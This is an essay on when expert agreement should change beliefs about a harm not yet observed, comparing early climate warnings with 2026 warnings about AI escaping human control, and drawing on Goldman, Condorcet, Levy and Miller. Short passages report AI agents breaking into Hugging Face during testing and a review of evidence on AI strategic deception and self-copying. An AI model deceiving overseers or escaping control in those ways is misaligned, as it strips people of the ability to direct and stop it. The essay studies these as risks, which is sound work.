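# When expert consensus should move us on a future risk: climate change and AI compared

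## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists and engineers sometimes warn of a serious harm before anyone can observe it. When these experts agree, everyone else has to decide how far that agreement should change what they believe and do. This problem belongs partly to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another, and partly to the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Climate change is the usual test case, because scientists predicted warming from carbon dioxide before they could detect it. Some people who fear that AI may escape human control think their warning is in the same position as the early climate warning, while others think the comparison is misleading.

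In 1979, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues told the US president's science office in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* that a continued rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet. *Science* ran a summary in November under a headline about "gloomsday predictions" that had no fault. W. Barbat, covering the story in All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, added that the panel's members had done little work on carbon dioxide before, and that the Academy had wanted an impartial check. A newspaper reader at the time could not run a climate model or tell a good one from a bad one, and no one had yet distinguished the predicted warming from ordinary variation in the temperature record.

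A reader in 2026 faces a similar situation. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents findings on a security breach that summer from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the online platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) described current firewalls as "unravelling" in its first line. The reader cannot audit an AI model, and no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control.

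### The terms

A car can illustrate each term. Many engines have a rubber timing belt that keeps the valves in step with the pistons. In many of those engines, if the belt snaps at speed, the pistons can hit the valves. Suppose a driver knows nothing about engines and owns a car that runs perfectly but has an old timing belt.

*Expert consensus* is very wide, though not necessarily complete, agreement on a claim among the people best qualified to judge it. If nearly every mechanic thinks a car belt of a given age is likely to fail, mechanics have a consensus, even if one garage owner insists that belts last forever. Philosophers have argued about whether a consensus can include dissenters. Miller's review of the debate, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, cites a stricter view on which any dissent within the expert community means there is no consensus. Miller replies that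 a large community will nearly always contain a few dissenters. For example, some scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still clearly a consensus that it does.

It is harder to say who counts as qualified. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, avoids false ones better than the vast majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, which may be undeserved. Outsiders can see the reputation but have to infer whether the person is an expert.

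*Direct evidence* is observation of the predicted harm itself, or of a measured signal of it. The driver gets direct evidence when the belt snaps, which is too late to prevent it. Theory, models, analogies and early signs are indirect evidence, as are the small cracks a mechanic might find in the rubber.

*First-order evidence* is evidence about the claim itself, such as a measurement or an experiment. The cracks and the mileage are first-order evidence that the belt will fail. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about what the first-order evidence shows. The mechanics' agreement is higher-order evidence because it shows the driver that people who understand cracks and mileage find them alarming. Feldman (2009) describes higher-order evidence similarly, as evidence about the existence or significance of first-order evidence, though philosophers have no settled definition.

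The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of their standard example, in which a pilot named Aisha correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed, and she knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. Many philosophers think this should lower her confidence, even though her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has. Others think she should go on believing what the gauges support. A layperson who hears of an expert consensus is in an easier position than Aisha, because she has made no calculation of her own that the new information could contradict. She simply learns that a body of evidence she cannot read probably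 supports one conclusion.

People often confuse the distinction between direct and indirect evidence with the one between first-order and higher-order evidence, as when they complain that a warning has "no evidence, only opinions" behind it. A physicist's calculation of how much heat a gas will trap is indirect evidence of future warming, because it isn't an observation of warming, but it is still first-order evidence. A poll of physicists is higher-order evidence. In 1979 the physicists had first-order evidence, while the reader had little besides higher-order evidence.

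*Deference* is adopting the experts' view because it is theirs, without judging their arguments oneself. The driver defers if she books the repair on the mechanics' word. When experts contradict one another, the layperson has two broad ways to choose, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*: assess the issue, or assess the reliability of the people speaking. Assessing the issue is unpromising because she lacks the experts' training, but she has some ability to assess their reliability. In an example from Goldman, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears a stranger naming the make and colour of each passing vehicle. He has some reason to believe the stranger, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, even though he has learned nothing new about the traffic.

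### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

A claim about the future can have strong support before any direct evidence exists. This support usually comes from a known mechanism, from a model that has passed tests on things people can already observe, or from early signs. By 1979, the claim that carbon dioxide would warm the climate had much of this support. Physicists knew that the gas absorbs infrared radiation, and they had checked their methods of calculating the effect against laboratory measurements. They had also measured the rise in its concentration in the air, from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334. They had not yet measured the resulting warming, and Charney and colleagues thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay it by decades.

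That delay affects how much the missing evidence should count. The absence of a harm is evidence against a prediction only to the extent that the harm would have appeared by now if the prediction were true. Someone might start by giving a warning a 50 percent chance of being right. If a correct warning meant only a 5 percent chance of visible harm by now, and a wrong one meant no chance, then seeing no harm should lower that estimate to about 49 percent. If a correct warning meant a 90 percent chance of visible harm by now, seeing none should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. But a groundless warning that predicts nothing observable before the disaster also loses almost no credibility when no harm appears, so such a warning has to be judged on its indirect evidence.

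For AI, that indirect evidence exists but is patchy. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The grade was low mainly because the experiments took place in artificial settings that may not resemble real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the team also points out that the evidence earned only a weak grade even though the sample probably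 over-represents striking positive results. They add that nobody may be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities responsibly, whereas the driver can learn from the many belts that have already snapped in other people's cars.

Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as an early sign or as direct evidence depends on how the predicted harm is defined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People stopped the Hugging Face agents, so the breach is an early sign under that definition. The UN panel uses a looser definition, under which humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach could count as a first, small piece of direct evidence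 under that definition, though it is not an observation of catastrophe under either one.

### Three questions

People arguing about expert warnings often confuse three questions: whether experts agree, whether their agreement makes the claim likely, and whether that likelihood justifies action.

Whether experts agree is a factual question, and the answer depends heavily on the exact claim. Experts can agree that a danger deserves study while disagreeing about whether it will occur. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and surveys of AI researchers try to measure that spread. In 1979 the agreement on climate covered the direction of the change and its rough size, but Charney's group said that it could not yet predict the effects on particular regions.

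Whether agreement makes a claim likely depends on why the experts agree. The best explanation may be that the claim is true, that the experts share a bias, or that they all relied on a single source. Miller compares the intuition that Galileo was right against the common opinion of his day with the intuition that, for every Galileo, there were hundreds of contrarians whom history has forgotten because they were wrong. Counting the experts on each side will not settle which case one is in. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a reader who comes across the findings of both in 2026 is not seeing two fully separate warnings. Dozens of other people worked on each, so the panel's findings still add some support, but less than a wholly separate inquiry would.

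The third question brings in costs and values, on which a climatologist or a computer scientist has no special authority. If a new belt costs €600 and a wrecked engine €4,000, and the driver cares only about the money, the repair pays for itself once the chance of failure passes 15 percent. A mechanic can estimate that chance, but it is for the driver to say what she can afford and how much she would mind breaking down on a motorway at night. Experts often respect this boundary themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, makes no specific policy recommendations.

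An asteroid shows how much the answers can differ. A telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's record, *2024 YR4*, gives its diameter as about 60 metres. By late January its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 percent, the network's threshold for a formal warning. The experts agreed that it would probably miss. With the odds at 2.3 percent, NASA still called an impact "an extremely low possibility", and the astronomer Colin Snodgrass, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent*, expected it to "pass by harmlessly".

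Even so, observatories kept tracking the asteroid, and NASA arranged for the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size. Telescope time costs little compared with damage to a city, and there was little time left to observe the asteroid. According to IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4*, it would be too faint to see from early April 2025 until June 2028. The notice also said that by the end of the viewing period the odds of impact might rise to a couple of tens of percent, but would more likely fall back below 1 percent.

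The odds rose at first because each new observation narrowed the band of positions the asteroid could occupy on the date in question, and as long as Earth lay inside the band, it took up a growing share of it. The odds reached a record 3.1 percent. Then, according to an editor's note to Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025), one night's data cut them to 1.5 percent within hours of the story's publication. In IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, three calculating centres put the figure at 0.004 percent. The centres worked largely from the same pooled observations, so their agreement was a better check on the calculations than on the observations themselves.

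During those weeks the experts agreed about as closely as experts ever do. An impact was never likely, but close tracking was still worth paying for. By the end of February, there was no longer a case for treating the asteroid as a threat.

### Four views

People who disagree about how to treat a warning of future harm mostly hold one of four views, or a mixture of them:

- Defer to the experts: laypeople who cannot judge the arguments do best to believe what the experts agree on.
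- Ask how the agreement arose: a consensus deserves weight to the extent that experts reached it by separate routes and in response to evidence.
- Act on the stakes: if the harm would be grave enough, precautions can be justified whether or not the experts agree that it is coming.
- Wait for stronger evidence: when a warning rests on theory and early signs, costly measures should usually be held back until observation bears it out.

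Someone can hold more than one of these at once, for instance by deferring to astronomers about the odds and then deciding what to spend based only on the stakes. Acting on the stakes and waiting are the hardest to combine. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between them the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to the harm.

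## The case for deferring to experts

The best argument for deferring to experts rests on error rates. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the driver with the old timing belt is right 55 percent of the time and mechanics are right 85 percent of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the mechanics will be right in about 82 percent of the cases where they and she disagree. In some of those cases she will feel sure that she has noticed something they missed. But she will often feel just as sure when she is wrong, and unless she can tell which feelings to trust, she will make the fewest mistakes by taking the mechanics' view every time.

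A field with a poor forecasting record can still deserve a layperson's deference if her own guesses would be worse. She also can't easily avoid relying on somebody. People who reject the climatologists' view of warming have rarely built a climate model of their own, and many rely on a columnist or a friend instead.

The philosopher John Hardwig concluded from this dependence that laypeople's trust in experts is blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman thinks that goes too far, because a layperson can have evidence about how reliable a speaker is, as in his example of a blindfolded stranger naming passing cars.

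### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Deference gets harder when experts contradict each other. Suppose one mechanic tells a driver to replace a belt now, and another says it will last three more years. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, and assumes that the novice is unwilling to rely on any opinion she has about engines. He lists five sources of evidence for choosing between the experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of each one's expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

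She can't check most of the arguments herself, but she can watch how the mechanics respond to each other. If the first answers every point the second makes, and the second never answers the first, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and treats it as weak evidence, because a practised debater can seem well informed without being so.

Agreement and appraisals both rely on other people's judgment. The driver can ask more garages about the belt, or find out which of the two mechanics is better qualified. Goldman regards a qualification as a kind of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic claims that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials are therefore a poor check on a whole field. If its fundamental methods or claims are wrong, its best-qualified members will probably be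 wrong too.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. When only one of two experts has a stake in the answer, the novice has a reason to trust the other more. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because every additional expert the novice consults will then give her the same slanted view.

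He thinks track records may be the best source of the five. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. A layperson who repeatedly sees astronomers get such predictions right learns, without becoming an astronomer, that they know something she doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible wrong answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine out of thousands that works. She can then extend her trust to people these experts have trained or vouched for.

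Track records help least with warnings of unprecedented harm, because nobody can score a forecast of a disaster that has never happened. A layperson can check how well the same experts predicted nearer-term changes, such as how fast temperatures or AI abilities would rise over a few years, but must then assume that this skill carries over to the larger question.

### What agreement is worth

The agreement of other experts is the source of evidence with the most mathematics behind it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the first result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. A competent voter is one who is more likely to be right than wrong.

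If 11 independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. On average about three of the judges will be wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least six are, and the chance of that is about 8 percent. With three such judges, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, and with 101 it is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But if each of the 11 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure.

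Few real groups satisfy the independence assumption. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, like the members of many expert panels, share one body of evidence. If that evidence misleads in one case out of ten, a thousand competent people studying it will still mostly be wrong in that case, and enlarging the panel won't raise its accuracy much above 90 percent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. They had already proved a version of the modest conclusion (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) under assumptions they consider defensible. So a layperson has good reason to prefer a large body of experts to a lone expert, but can't be close to certain that the large body is right.

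A layperson can refine a rough estimate of a risk with Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Say she gives the risk a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks any given expert would warn of it with probability 0.7 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't. A warning is then 7/3 times as likely if the risk is real, so each independent warning multiplies her odds by 7/3. Her estimate rises from 10 percent to about 21 percent after one warning, 38 after two, 59 after three, 77 after four and 88 after five. An expert who studies the question and declines to warn multiplies her odds by 3/7, which cancels out one warning, so four warnings and one refusal leave her at 59 percent.

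Now suppose four of the five experts simply repeated what the first one said. They would have repeated it whether or not the risk was real, so their warnings don't change the odds, and she should stay at about 21 percent.

Usually she won't know whether the experts copied, and even a slight suspicion does a lot of damage. Suppose she begins with a 10 percent suspicion that four of the five are copies, and otherwise takes all five to be independent. Five warnings then bring her to only about 43 percent. If she thinks copying is as likely as not, they bring her to about 24 percent. The drop is so steep because five independent experts of this quality would rarely be unanimous, even about a real risk: it would happen about 17 percent of the time. Five experts who copy are always unanimous, so perfect agreement is itself some evidence of copying. (If each expert were much more reliable, unanimity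 would be less surprising and the suspicion would do less harm.)

### The dispute over independence

Goldman gives a general argument for ignoring copied opinions. The combined weight of two agreeing opinions is the product of two ratios. The first is how much more likely the first expert is to hold the belief if it is true than if it is false, which was 7/3 in the example. The second is the same ratio for the second expert, given that the first already holds the belief. If the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the belief is false as when it is true, this ratio equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. This holds even if the second expert agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

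Goldman illustrates the point with a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and with a rumour that someone hears from four people who all got it from the same source. Numbers alone therefore can't settle a dispute. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than the biologists do.

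Scientists can be independent in his sense even if they read each other's work. A second scientist might run a separate experiment, or she might read the first scientist's paper, think of several ways it could be wrong, rule them out and end up agreeing. Either way, she had a chance of catching any error.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and the rumour are unconvincing examples, and he offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. He still thinks there is some truth in Goldman's view, and looks for it in economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices. After a few similar choices, it can make sense for everyone else to ignore their own information and copy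 them, so that many people's choices end up depending on the judgment of the first few.

Copied opinions may still be worth something as evidence, because people choose whom to copy. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses an argument of this kind from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In his example, a student cheats in a logic exam by looking at her neighbours' answers. Anna has one answer, Beth has another, and Chad has copied Beth. If Chad copied Beth blindly, his answer shouldn't add support for hers. But if he first satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is reliable, and her answer looks a little better than Anna's.

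Barnett proposes a test that handles both versions. An additional opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted it with certainty. If Chad copies Beth blindly, his answer is certain to match hers, so it adds nothing. If he first vets Beth and might have rejected her, his agreement isn't certain, so it adds something. And if the cheating student already knew that Chad had approved of Beth, she should have taken his approval into account before seeing his answer, so she learns nothing more from the answer itself.

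His test also detects dependence between people who haven't copied one another. Barnett imagines two ways of telling the sex of a chicken, one from its head movements and the other from its strut, each right 90 percent of the time. Dawn uses the head movements and says the chicken is female, while millions of people use the strut and say it is male. If nobody misapplies either method, the millions were bound to agree, and an onlooker should put the odds at fifty-fifty, even if each of them discovered the method alone. Experts who run the same model on the same data are in a similar position, however little they talk to one another.

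Agreement can be strong evidence when it isn't predictable. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six and independently reach the same answer, confidence in that answer should rise from about 83 percent to 96 percent. It should rise further if they have complementary strengths and so rarely make the same mistake.

Experts on future risks often give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, works out how to combine them. In his example, an urn holds 25 white marbles and 25 black ones, and one of the 50 carries an invisible mark. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine random others. If seven of the ten are white, she puts the chance that the marked marble is white at 70 percent. A second expert who looks at the same jar will also say 70 percent, and a listener should stay at 70. But if the second expert sees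 the marked marble among nine different random marbles and still says 70 percent, the listener should go up to about 84 percent, whereas averaging the two experts' figures would give only 70.

The result is stranger for harms that seem unlikely at first. By Weatherson's formula, a listener who starts at 10 percent and hears 30 percent from each of two experts with entirely separate evidence should move to about 62 percent, even though both experts think the harm probably won't happen. Such cases must be rare. Weatherson observes that experts usually share training that outsiders lack, and that the more evidence they have in common, the closer the listener should stay to the figures they give.

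Experts need not avoid influencing one another. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a formal proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found that the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It treats more dependent and less dependent groups as equally likely to agree on a claim when the claim is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all of their extra agreement must then be on false claims. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable instead because it brings more critical viewpoints to bear on a hypothesis. Two experts may each be able to rule out some of the alternatives, but need to talk to rule out enough of them to reach the right answer. Talking then makes their opinions more reliable, even though they become less statistically independent.

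Barnett's test fits these cases better than a simple rule against counting copied opinions, but it is hard for a layperson to apply. She has to estimate how likely the experts would have been to agree if the claim were false, which depends on how they work, who trained them and what happens to those who dissent.

### How modest should one be?

In the autumn of 2017, two writers took opposite sides in a related debate about epistemic modesty, meaning reluctance to trust one's own judgment over other people's. The debate took place among rationalists, members of an online community who try to improve their reasoning using probability theory and psychology.

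Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too, because neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake. If Adam then raises his figure because the leaves look like oak leaves, he counts that evidence twice, since it already went into his 80 percent. On this view, an amateur's opinion should count for almost nothing against the opinions of people who have studied the subject for years.

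Lewis responds to the common objection that experts are biased by asking how amateurs are better. Economists may have political leanings, but so do amateurs who read economics, and the economists still know more. To justify overruling experts, critics would have to show that they are more reliable overall, not just that the experts have a flaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, attacked modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that institutions sometimes miss good ideas because nobody inside them gains by acting on them, and that an outsider who understands the incentives can tell when this is likely. According to a reader's summary in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book advises judging this case by case and holds that general maxims about how far to trust experts do more harm than good. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled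 *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), places the book between mainstream sources' excessive respect for high-status institutions and most outsiders' cynicism. The reviewer adds that people who claim to have spotted an institutional failure ought to have decent evidence that their judgment is above average.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. He compares this to dreaming. People spend about a third of their time asleep, and dreamers often believe they are awake. If a person's only evidence were her belief that she is awake, she should give herself a one-in-three chance of being asleep. But someone who is awake has much more evidence, and she can use it even though a dreamer can't. Similarly, he says, someone who has worked at reasoning well needn't assume that she is only as reliable as the average person who believes she has done so.

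He does defer to people, but for reasons a stranger might not see. He once spent about two months writing a lesson for discussion groups, while his colleague Anna Salamon urged him to find volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed. He says any outsider at the time would have thought he had the better record at teaching such things, but he has since been slow to disagree with her.

Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God when most of humanity does. Lewis replies that religious believers mostly didn't reach their views independently, and that better-informed groups lean towards atheism. He puts the probability of God's existence at roughly 10 percent. But he admits that deciding which groups are expert, and how independent they are, begins to look like judging the question for oneself. He imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive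 was on the way. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Someone who wants to defer to experts about AI faces the same difficulty if computer scientists, economists and security specialists give different answers.

For a layperson, Lewis's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's exceptions apply to people who have evidence that they can outdo the experts on the question at hand, and most people have no such evidence. But if everyone followed Lewis's rule, including the experts, they would echo one another and their agreement would lose its value. To avoid this, Lewis suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on how the evidence looks to them and one that also accounts for what everyone else believes, and that they usually share the first. Surveys of experts are more useful when respondents give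 that first estimate, but few surveys ask for it.

### Can a novice apply the tests?

Lewis and Goldman both assume that outsiders can tell, at least roughly, who the experts are. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that they can't do so in the disputes where people most need help. He agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at, but objects that it takes expertise to interpret them.

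Many of his examples come from disputes about climate change. A well-prepared industry spokesman can answer every objection smoothly, and may well seem more convincing than a real climatologist who has never learned to debate. Credentials don't settle whom to trust either, because the people who cast doubt on climate science recruited allies such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. When someone points out that a sceptic takes industry money, the sceptic replies that climate scientists depend on grants. Track records should be better evidence, but some contrarians say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record, and a layperson can't check whether that is true.

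Agreement is harder for novices to use than it looks. It seems the easiest of the five because newspapers report the consensus and anyone can look up how often other scientists cite a paper. But contrarians seldom deny that most experts disagree with them. They say that the experts have succumbed to groupthink, and to answer that, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another. Levy stresses that scientists have to do so a great deal. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. The right amount of reliance differs from field to field, and only someone who knows the field can say when it is excessive.

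When experts pass judgment on a field outside their own, philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" and generally regard the judgments as unreliable. In Levy's view, a novice who decides between rival experts does much the same thing with even less training.

Levy doesn't conclude that laypeople should stop trusting experts or that they can't learn from them. In practice, he says, people use Goldman's tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the people it employs, and then the claims those people endorse. This works well for people who start by trusting reliable institutions. Those who start by trusting unreliable ones can apply the same tests just as carefully and end up further from the truth. Levy therefore has little advice for individuals. He would rather see societies make the signs of trustworthiness harder to fake, for instance by giving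 reliable news sources a wider reach.

Levy's argument is strongest for long-running disputes in which one side has the money and the motive to imitate expertise. He acknowledges that the tests filter out some bad testimony, and that disputes tend not to last where a track record is public and easy to read. The disputes that do last are the ones the tests failed to settle, so they make the tests look worse than they are across all the questions people bring to experts. But his point about agreement is hard to answer when the warning is about a harm nobody has yet seen. A layperson may be unable to tell five independent warnings from five copies of one warning, and in the example above the independent warnings leave that person at 88 percent and the copies at 21 percent.

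## The case for asking how the agreement was reached

People who ask how an agreement arose think it is evidence only when the experts' knowledge best explains it. Five mechanics could each warn a driver about a worn belt without copying one another, but if they all earn a commission on new belts, the commission could explain their agreement better than their knowledge does.

Miller defends this idea in detail in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He starts from everyday reasoning. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese in the cupboard and sees a hole underneath it concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains the clues. Agreement among experts is also a clue. They may agree because they have found out the claim is true, but luck, a shared bias or a wish to look united could also produce agreement. If one of these three explains it better,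 the agreement gives a layperson no reason to believe the claim.

### Luck, bias and show

Luck is the simplest of the rival explanations. A man who glances at a stopped watch just when it shows the right time has a true belief, but he doesn't know the time. A whole field can likewise reach the right answer by a method that would usually have given a wrong one.

Shared bias is more common, and it can have several sources. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A few correctly thought that bacteria were responsible. Miller finds several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and the theory's supporters had little status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies sold antacids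 that patients took continually, and had little to gain from antibiotics that would cure those patients in a single course. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself. He and his colleague Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

The ulcer case, in which different biases did push the same way, counts against a proposal from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. He argued that when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, knowledge is the best explanation, because many different biases are unlikely to all favor the same conclusion. Miller adds that Tucker makes such coincidences look rarer than they are by requiring complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason, all 100 will accept it only about 0.6 percent of the time, but at least 90 will accept it almost 99 percent of the time. This requires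 strong biases. If each person's chance were 60 percent, at least 90 would almost never accept the claim, so Tucker is right that weak biases are unlikely to explain agreement among a large, varied majority.

Experts can also agree for show, knowing that they disagree in private.

### The 1956 radiation report

In June 1956, amid public worry about fallout from nuclear tests, the US National Academy of Sciences released a report on the biological effects of radiation. Its genetics panel had to advise on how much radiation exposure was acceptable. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006) uses the panel to study how scientists choose between reaching a consensus and accurately reporting how far they disagree. According to Miller's summary, the geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe levels because they feared that physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject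 if geneticists looked divided, and because they believed that the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

*Of Epistemes and Insects* recounts the panel's main dispute, which the geneticist James Crow, a panel member, later described. Hermann Muller, who had discovered about thirty years earlier that radiation causes mutations, wanted to estimate the total harm to all future generations as lost fitness, meaning reduced survival and reproduction. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness. The panel compromised by using Muller's method, but not exclusively.

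The panel only partly masked the disagreement. It admitted in print that geneticists differed over exact numbers, and it reported estimates from 5 to 150 roentgens or more for the dose that would double the natural mutation rate. But it also stressed that all geneticists reached the same basic conclusions, and a newspaper reader was more likely to remember that.

Most of the public attention went to a separate "Report to the Public", which the Academy sent to libraries across the country. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) describes letters from 1960 in which four panel members, including Muller, said that the panel had never approved this report. Staff from the magazine *Scientific American* had written it, and the panel's chairman, the mathematician Warren Weaver, had accepted it in a hurry. Muller objected particularly to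 a sentence saying that mutations with observable effects were "believed to be universally harmful". Laypeople who accepted that sentence because they trusted the panel were relying on the magazine's staff.

Money may have discouraged corrections. Weaver also worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded several of the geneticists. In February 1956 he told the panel that he would press the foundation for substantial new support for genetics if they ended up with "a real case for it". Calabrese and Giordano suggest that this made the members reluctant to embarrass him, but concede that they are speculating. Calabrese has also long criticized the model of radiation risk that the panel helped to establish, in which even the smallest dose does some harm, as UMass Amherst's *New Calabrese Paper Continues Criticism of NAS* shows. The letters are good evidence of who approved the public report,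 but much weaker evidence of anyone's motives.

The geneticists had concealed some of their disagreements, but more candour would not have corrected all their errors. In 1956 most radiation geneticists sincerely believed that genetic damage accumulated and that cells could not repair it, so that only the total dose mattered. Two years later William Russell, another member of the panel, published experiments showing that the reproductive cells of mice could repair some of the damage, especially when the radiation arrived slowly.

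Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that scientists who lack a consensus should not report only the majority's view, because this can hide the reasons and evidence behind the different positions. Reports that set out those positions would have helped readers in 1956 see which of the panel's claims everyone accepted and which were compromises.

### Three conditions for trusting an agreement

Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out agreement that comes from luck or bias or is only for show. First, the experts must share standards, which means using their main terms in the same sense and accepting the same rules for what counts as evidence. The 1994 UN population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document in which phrases such as "reproductive rights" were vague enough for governments to read them differently. According to the study he cites, this let them act as if they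 agreed. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics says about reality meet the condition because they all use the same equations. But their consensus covers only the equations and the results these predict, so a layperson shouldn't treat it as support for any particular interpretation.

The second condition is that several lines of evidence appear to converge. A pattern that shows up under only one kind of microscope may come from the instrument, but one that shows up under several kinds is probably in the sample. Miller would rather check for varied evidence directly than look for independent experts, since people who have never met may still use the same method. He asks only that the evidence *appear* to converge because respectable ways of combining different kinds of studies can give different answers. The experts also must not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to point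 the other way.

Miller's third condition is social diversity. Suppose researchers agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and population studies and chemical analyses both support them, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped to pay for all the studies. The lines of evidence still converge, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. To rule that out, we would want the consensus to include researchers without industry funding, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Miller also wants diversity as a guard against influences that nobody has thought of, much as a clinical trial assigns patients at random to balance out unknown differences between them. As an example of such an influence, he cites the anthropologist Emily Martin, who argued that biologists overlooked the egg's active role in fertilisation because they pictured it as a sleeping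 beauty awaiting a prince.

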